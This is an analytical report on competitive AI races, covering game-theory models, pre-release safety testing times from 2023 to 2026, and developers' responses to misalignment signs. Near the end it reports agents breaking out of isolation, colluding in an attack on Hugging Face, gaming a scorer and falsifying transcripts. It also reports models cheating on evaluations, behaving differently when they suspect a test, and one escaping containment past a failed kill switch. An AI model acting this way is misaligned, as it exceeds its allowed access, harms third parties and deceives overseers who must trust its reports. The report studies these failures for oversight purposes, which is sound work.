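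Adding competitors usually raises the risk, partly because the two best teams tend to be closer in capability. When capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises the risk in the same example from 42% to 67%. But when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, more competitors can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

The formula *D*/*e* also holds only if the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which luck also affects the result. If a small advantage raises the chance of winning only slightly, a team gains little by cutting safety, so it takes fewer risks. The model reduces to *D*/*e* only when luck plays no part. Frontier AI may be close to that case if more computing power reliably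 produces better models, but it would be further away if one clever idea could put a trailing company in front.

Luck also changes how information affects safety. When each side's progress is public, rivals who are far apart take more care, while rivals who are close cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless small advantages are very likely to decide the race. Inspections that reveal each side's progress could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how predictable AI research is.

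Their historical examples include the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik shows the other effect. The Soviet lead in space was real, public and small, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. In both cases a government hurried because of what it believed about a rival, but neither case shows how much safety it gave up.

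### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

It seems natural to think that a bad enough catastrophe would make both sides stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In this model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. It costs *I* to deploy and gives the winner a prize worth *V* if it is aligned, which has probability π. More time for safety research raises π. If the AGI is misaligned, both players suffer a loss *C*, whoever deployed it. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

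- for the player who deploys first, π*V* − (1 − π)*C* − *I*
- for the other player, −(1 − π)*C*.

Deploying first is better by π*V* − *I*. The cost of catastrophe has disappeared, because a player who comes second suffers it too.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the chance of alignment is 60% and a catastrophe causes a loss of 200. Deploying first is then worth −30 on average, and coming second is worth −80. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 400 instead, these figures fall to −110 and −160. Deploying first is better by 50 in both cases, even though it loses heavily on average.

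Tan calls the range of prizes that produces this outcome the "suicide region". Within it, a player does better by deploying first than by coming second, but would do better still if nobody deployed. In the example, the region runs from about 17 to 150. A worse catastrophe widens the range in which players race against their own interests. Doubling the harm raises the upper limit to about 283 and leaves the lower limit unchanged.

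The cost *C* would cancel out even without the winner-takes-all assumption, because it would still appear in both payoffs if the runner-up received a share of the prize. But that share would reduce the advantage of going first, so Tan needs it to be small or zero for the suicide region to be wide.

The assumption of symmetry matters more, because the cost of catastrophe cancels out when the catastrophe is equally bad for both players and equally likely whoever deploys. If a player thinks its own AGI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's, that cost becomes a reason to hurry. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and it makes both players hurry when each thinks it is the more careful one.

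By the same reasoning, a company with evidence against its own model may do better to let a rival deploy first. Suppose the leader now gives its AGI only a 30% chance of being aligned but still gives the rival's 60%. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 200, deploying first is worth −120 to the leader and letting the rival deploy is worth −80, even though the leader gets nothing if the rival succeeds. The committee in *AI 2027* would be in Tan's trap only if it believed that DeepCent's AI was nearly as likely to be misaligned as Agent-4.

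Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because learning that a catastrophe would be worse than expected does not change the players' choice. But people might also learn from such a disaster that misalignment is more likely than they thought, which can change the choice in the model. If the chance of alignment fell to 10% for both players, the expected prize would just cover the cost of deployment, and there would be no advantage in going first.

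Tan's argument depends most on the assumption that someone is about to deploy. Tan compares going first with coming second, and describes a race already under way in which the opponent accelerates by default. If both players held back, each would get 0, which is better than −30. A player who trusted the other to wait would therefore wait as well.

### The same cost as a reason to cooperate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models two countries deciding whether to develop AGI at an ordinary or accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets a benefit *A*, and the second gets a smaller benefit, *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other has a less than even chance, *x*, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risks of misalignment, misuse and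 war.

Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 25%. A country that accelerates alone then gains 20. The table shows one country's payoffs when the cost is below 20 and when it is above 20.

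| What the two countries do | Payoff if *c* = 10 | Payoff if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates and the other holds back | 70 | 50 |
| It holds back and the other accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

With the lower cost, accelerating is always better. With the higher cost, a country does best to copy the other.

If a rival is certain to accelerate, accelerating is better by 20 in both columns. The cost cancels here too, because the country incurs it whether or not it accelerates. Tan therefore agrees with Abraham and colleagues about how to respond to a rival that will definitely race, but they differ over whether to take the rival's racing as given.

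The harm from a catastrophe, *c*, doesn't deter a country that is sure its rival will accelerate, but it matters when the country is unsure. If *c* is 30, holding back is better unless the country thinks its rival is more than 33% likely to accelerate. If *c* is 100, that threshold rises to 80%.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion and call the situation a "trust dilemma". They argue that the belief that superintelligence would be militarily decisive makes a race dangerous as well as attractive.

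The RAND model makes the doubtful assumption that a second country's acceleration adds no further risk. If two rushed projects are more dangerous than one, a country has some reason to hold back even when its rival won't. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. They also assume that both countries agree about the costs and benefits, but real governments might not.

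In another version, the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. Cooperation is easier if AGI probably won't arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, because a country that breaks an agreement has more to lose. An intelligence explosion would make cooperation much harder, since there might be very few rounds left in which to punish cheating.

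### When catching up makes a race safer

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller lead always means less safety when capabilities are public. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that the effect of a smaller lead depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the trailing one is. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At each stage, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

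A state that is far behind, or that could accept losing, does not risk deploying the technology. If it catches up, it starts to deploy, and the total risk rises. A hostile state that is behind but still has a real chance of winning deploys its most powerful version immediately, because it expects to lose if it waits. In that case, closing the gap reduces the risk, because the state could get the same performance from a version it understood better and might also hope to win later with a safe one.

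This makes the trailing state's decisions as important as the leader's. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has a stolen model and a government that fears for its survival, and it trails by only a few months, so it resembles the hostile and capable state that gambles. Stafford and colleagues add that the leader may respond by taking more risks to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

They also find that making a technology slightly safer can increase the total risk by leading states to deploy it more often. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states hold back at first if deploying their most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%. If safety research cuts that risk to just under 17%, both deploy it at every stage. Larger improvements reduce the total risk. Small improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states may be deploying the dangerous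 version anyway.

### A race game with human players

These models describe what rational players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others dropped out, timed out or failed to qualify.

Each participant ran a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. A company that chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent got 2.4 points, and the opponent got 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, each got 2 points, and if both chose Safe, each got 1. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.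 The company ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the points if they tied.

Players who won or tied also risked losing everything, and the risk grew each time they chose Unsafe. Those who chose it in every round faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group, and those who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of willingness to gamble did not predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe modestly more often than the other two.

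The clearest pattern, found in an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices, was that the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the idea that one company's shortcuts encourage another's, but the analysis can't show that the opponent's choice caused the response.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant and not significant in a similar analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. With these situations combined, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps partly because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead.

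Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment cannot show how much competition itself increased risk-taking. A reckless winner could lose only its own points, so the experiment does not test Tan's claim about shared catastrophes. It offers some evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness, but very little about how a company would use a two-month lead.

Language models are a poor substitute for human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a follow-up in which AI models played similar races with two to five players. The models differed in how they responded to risk, to opponents and to being ahead, and a model that could recall the rules did not always keep track of the game.

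### What would reverse the result

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes full safety precautions once its lead is at least as large as its rival's enmity. The model assumes that a leader with time to spare will use it for safety, but the Americans in *AI 2027* do not.

**More compatible values** have the same effect. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader can maintain complete safety if enmity falls to 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a bargain in which the trailing state gives up a dangerous technology in exchange for other technical knowledge from the leader. They find that when the rewards of winning are high, this can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is moderate.

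**Liability** makes the player who deploys pay a penalty that its rival does not. In the example with a prize of 100, a penalty of 125 for deploying a misaligned AGI would remove the advantage of going first. The penalty would have to be 400, twice the cost of a catastrophe, to make the player as cautious as someone who cared equally about both sides. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much, but thinks smaller penalties would still help. Since no court could collect after human extinction, Tan proposes that developers put up the money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

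**A shared prize** reduces the fear of coming second. In the same example, the advantage of going first disappears if the runner-up receives about 42% of the prize, and with an equal split nobody would sacrifice anything to be first. Tan suggests a treaty that redistributes the gains from AGI. The promise to share is least credible in the kind of race where it matters most, because a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to honor it.

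**Safety work that improves the product** weakens Armstrong and colleagues' starting assumption that every precaution slows a team down. In a discussion of their paper, *AI arms race*, a commenter points out that developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work well in the real world. If precautions slow a team down only half as much, the leader's safety level doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4 in the example with an enmity of 0.5. If they don't slow it down at all, the team gains nothing by cutting them.

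This probably applies to some kinds of safety work much more than others. Companies have a commercial reason to stop AI systems from deleting files or inventing answers, because customers notice these failures. But customers would not notice a model that does excellent work while hiding its goals, and a company may spend months looking for such a model without improving its product.

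## Competition and the time given to safety testing, 2023–2026

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, but they and their testers sometimes reveal how long a model was tested before release. Testing time is therefore one way to check whether a close rival leads real developers to cut safety.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

ChatGPT's success in late 2022 set off a rush of launches. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine the next day. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, the day Anthropic launched Claude. The *Financial Times* later reported that testers had spent six months on GPT-4. But Microsoft's chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4 since February, so some members of the public were using the model about five weeks before its official release.

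OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4o, in May 2024. Three people familiar with the matter told the *Washington Post* that the safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date. The company invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the *Post*, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that the tests took one week, which was enough time to finish them, but that the schedule had been "squeezed". The same employee called it "not the best way to do it", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*.

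OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's public account of the model's abilities, risks and safety tests, describes a longer process. More than 100 outside red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, tested successive versions from early March to late June. Both accounts can be true, because the single week covered only one set of tests. But the red teaming continued for about six weeks after the model's public release.

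In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that testers had only days to evaluate o3, which OpenAI was about to release, according to a summary in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved described less thorough tests and too few resources, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI agents without payment from developers, received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025, according to a copy of its report on the Longterm Wiki. The blogger miclchen collects later figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5, which it first received four weeks before release, and two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight days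 for GPT-5.5. METR's time rose and then fell, whereas a comparison of GPT-4 with o3 suggests a steady collapse.

### Late and missing documents

OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on 8 August 2024, almost three months after launch. Several developers were late in 2025 too. Google published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking left out GPT-5.4 Pro, another version of the model.

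METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates its GPT-4o evaluation to August 2024 and its evaluation of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to October, four months after that model's release. These dates don't prove that the tests were run late, because evaluators may need time to write up their results. But customers and governments have to decide whether to trust the model before those results are published.

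OpenAI was more punctual in late 2026. It released GPT-6.2 on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*) and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) the same day. New requirements in California and the European Union may have helped. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a framework explaining how its practices fit them.

### The models of 2026

It is easier to find out who tested the newest models than how long the testing took. In June METR (2026) published a "preliminary evaluation" of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were not enough to establish one. METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident judgement would require more time,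 more tests and more information from Anthropic.

Later that month OpenAI gave METR much deeper access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, cites tests by METR. But Anthropic reportedly gave the UK government's AI Security Institute no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same week, lists alignment evaluations by the institute and Apollo Research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the institute's tests of GPT-6.2,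 which came out eight days after Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Model and launch | What sources report about testing | Where the report comes from | Nearby launches or events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months | Press report, via The Decoder | Bing's chatbot, February; Claude, same day |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for tests of catastrophic risks | Employees, via the Sun Journal | Google's developer conference, next day |
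| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red teaming from March to June | Company document by OpenAI | As above |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | One week of access for METR | Outside evaluator, via the Longterm Wiki | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three days earlier |
| o3, April 2025 | Days | Leak, via The Decoder | Llama 4, eleven days earlier |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks at METR | Outside evaluator, via miclchen | Claude Opus 4.1, two days earlier |
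| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks at METR | Outside evaluator, via miclchen | Gemini 3 Pro, one day earlier |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Eight days at SecureBio | Compilation by miclchen | – |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Quick test at METR, length not given | Outside evaluator, METR | METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, 17 days later |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Tests by METR | Company document by Anthropic | GPT-6 Astra, two days later |
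| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Tests by the UK institute and Apollo | Company document by OpenAI | Claude Fable 5.1, two days earlier |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Tests by the UK institute | Commentary by Mowshowitz | Claude Fable 5.2, eight days earlier |

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Shortly after the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks. OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before making an adjustment, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

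This reasoning makes some sense for misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing. It doesn't apply to misalignment, because a second model that might be scheming is an additional danger. If each of two models independently had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 19%.

Two companies with this rule couldn't easily push each other to lower their safety standards, since they can't both be the more protective one. But a third company without the rule could lead both to lower theirs.

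The 2025 update also included a change that was not about rivals. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. In May 2026 OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and it still used the framework's risk thresholds for GPT-6.2. The competitor clause requires a public announcement, so outsiders should be able to tell if OpenAI ever uses it.

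In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive told *Time* that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

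Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". The company therefore loosened its commitment in anticipation of such a race.

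Its remaining promises about highly capable models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, depend on what competitors are doing:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
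- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these promises would require a company to pause in OpenBrain's position in *AI 2027*, where a rival is two months behind and there is no evidence that the rival is careful. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks that competitors already pose, it must publish an analysis of the competition. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision.

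The old promise was weaker than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writes that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Still, to break the old promise, the company would have had to rewrite it publicly, perhaps during a dispute about a dangerous model, and it no longer has to do that.

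These policies are the clearest evidence that competition influences safety decisions, because the companies state the connection themselves. But the policies describe what a developer might do in future, and neither company says it shortened a particular test because of a rival.

### Did rivals cause the shorter tests?

The reporting on o3 comes closest to linking a cut in testing time to particular rivals. Anonymous sources named three competitors, though the summary doesn't link the schedule to any one launch. The evidence that GPT-4o's launch date reduced the time for testing is fairly strong, since a member of the testing team admitted it. OpenAI released the model the day before Google's developer conference, but that doesn't show it chose the date because of Google.

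Close launch dates prove little when companies release models so often. If five developers each release six models a year at random times, any given model has about a 60% chance of coming out within a week of a rival's. OpenAI also took some time over GPT-6 Astra, giving it to a select group of customers before making it widely available, even though the company's releases had fallen behind its rivals' pace, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

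Tests can also be shorter for innocent reasons, such as automation. OpenAI's safety lead has defended automated testing as a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR described using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR judge that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating.

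Companies also increasingly update models without fully retraining them, as The Decoder notes, so much of what they learned from the previous version may still apply. A developer that once released one model a year after 12 weeks of tests, and now releases six a year, each after two weeks of tests, still tests for 12 weeks a year.

Testing less often can allow more careful testing. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six because three months left teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

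These explanations work best for familiar tests and small updates. A more capable model may need new tests, as METR found with Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR's measurement depended heavily on how it counted the cheating attempts. Testing a model during development also leaves some doubt about the version the company releases. If models become harder to assess each year, a testing period that stays the same length may produce less thorough assessments.

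The length of a safety test is a crude measure of how much it reveals. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its results for GPT-5 weren't misleading. Evaluators might learn more in a week with that kind of information and a model's raw reasoning than in a month with an ordinary customer's access.

Leaks are also selective, since employees who think the tests are adequate have little reason to call a reporter. But some critics of OpenAI gave their names. Jan Leike, who resigned as an executive days after GPT-4o's launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left that February, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet a launch date. Both statements support the claim that OpenAI hurried its safety work to release products, but they don't show that rivals were the reason, since the prospect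 of revenue might have been enough.

### When competition improves safety

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also raise standards. He says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, which then almost always become much more interested in that practice. Amodei sees a similar effect on some customers. He has an obvious interest in this account, but concedes that a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition is "very real". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026.

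The release of Claude Fable 5 in June shows that a developer in a hurry can sacrifice usefulness instead of safety. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company set the model's safeguards to block some harmless requests so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and a less capable model then answers instead. With more time, Anthropic could have made the safeguards more precise. This approach works for misuse because a developer can add a filter to a finished model, but filtering users' requests does not address the model's own goals.

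Fear of rivals can also improve security. OpenAI strengthened GPT-6.2's protections against unauthorised distillation, in which someone trains another model on its answers. A company has a commercial reason to prevent this even if it cares little about catastrophic risks.

### Models that customers never see

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 internally, so there is no launch date to meet and there are no customers to complain. Competition would still affect testing, because when AI speeds up algorithmic progress 25 times, a company that spends a week testing a model before using it gives up about half a year of ordinary progress. The pressure to skip tests could therefore be much greater than before a commercial launch. But a company could start by using the model for a few closely monitored tasks, which is harder to do after a public release.

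Companies have some rules for using their models internally. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which means a model has to pass before staff can use it. OpenAI says its broader governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where the concern is a model that gets around human oversight.

Anthropic's regular risk reports must cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic decides, between reports, that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. At OpenBrain's pace, 30 days is enough for algorithmic progress that would ordinarily take about two years. Staff may already be using the model during that time.

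Outsiders can examine an AI developer's internal work, but competition limits what they can publish. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for the report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

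Employees may be better placed than customers to object to the use of a secret model, because customers don't know it exists. Anthropic must show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can then raise concerns, although many of them may share the company's fear of falling behind.

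## How developers respond to warning signs of misalignment

The third link in the pattern requires people to keep using their model despite evidence that it may be misaligned, as the committee in *AI 2027* votes six to four to do. Scenarios tend not to distinguish clearly between three explanations for such a decision: fear of a rival, ambiguous evidence, and judgement biased by hope or habit.

### Three reasons to carry on

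Leaders who believe a warning may still continue because they fear a rival more. They would stop if the rival stopped, so an agreement between the two might work. Leaders who find the evidence too weak to act on would change their minds after a better test, whatever the rival did. Some leaders no longer take warnings seriously, because they badly want the model to be safe or because earlier warnings came to nothing. A longer lead over the rival wouldn't help them, and a better test might not either. They would need a rule they had agreed to in advance, or someone else to decide.

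Ambiguous warning signs alone can justify considerable further use of a model. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company thinks its new model has a 20% chance of scheming. A probe flags 90% of scheming models but also 30% of harmless ones. If it flags this model, the chance of scheming rises only to about 43%. A careful company with no competitors might keep using the model for routine work while investigating.

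The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows how habit can lead people to accept a warning sign. The evening before the January 1986 launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather because cold might stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and seven astronauts died when a seal failed. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, but each of those shuttles had returned safely, and the people in charge had come to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this "the normalization of deviance".

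Habit was not the only cause. NASA also had a crowded launch schedule, and the engineers could not prove that cold was the problem. But waiting a few days to launch the shuttle would not have let another country win a race.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but by 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. By then, about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

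OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks, and most of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had such tasks. They expected an automatic scorer to disqualify answers they had obtained illegitimately. According to Wijk and colleagues, the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the scorer worked.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but thought it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. Agents also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The falsifications were small, and those the agents explained were aimed at the scorer, not the staff.

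This was misalignment by any ordinary definition, since OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into another company. But the agents were trying to get a passing score, not to take over, so they were more like the reward-seeking systems that Kokotajlo considers in his forecast of AI goals than like Agent-4. They also reasoned in words that people could read afterwards, whereas Agent-4 reasons in lists of numbers.

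The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any redaction of information important to their conclusions.

It is not clear that anyone at OpenAI overrode a warning in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Developers get no warning from behavior they don't observe, so scenarios in which a diligent safety team catches the model and writes a memo may overestimate how closely developers monitor their models. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. That gives a company in a hurry a reason to leave some runs unmonitored, though nothing public shows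 that this was OpenAI's reason.

### OpenAI stops twice

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restored this work gradually. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer.

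Misalignment was only part of the reason OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, separately said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

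OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, four days after Anthropic said that the safeguards in its risk report made a pause on its own most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI stopped some of its work while its closest competitor was publicly declining to do the same, which a leader driven only by rivalry would not have done.

But pausing can also help a company compete, because losing researchers may set it back more than losing two weeks of training. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Several senior safety staff had already left.

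OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level but judged the safeguards good enough for release, and the model came out that month. OpenAI based its case partly on a test modelled on the July attack, in which it gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting but off-limits targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the agents in July, went for those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

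That is a real improvement on a known failure, but it is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet, especially if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model would behave well in the test 10% of the time. A clean result then lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2%. If a misaligned model would instead recognise the test and behave well 80% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 17%.

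In September 2025, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it might be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some tests. Anthropic released the model and described it as its most aligned so far.

Both companies compared the new model with earlier ones. This is useful to customers, who would otherwise keep using the older model. But it doesn't show that the new model is safe enough, especially for Astra, whose predecessor had taken part in a mass break-in. If each release only has to improve on the last, standards can drift, much as they did with the shuttle's seals, even without a rival.

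The August safeguards soon failed. On 20 September an internal research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The kill switch also failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI had restarted its large run under stricter requirements 23 days before the incident, evidently without having secured its training environment.

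OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, a broader halt than the one in August, and had resumed by 23 October. During the halt, the company proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use, as a goal.

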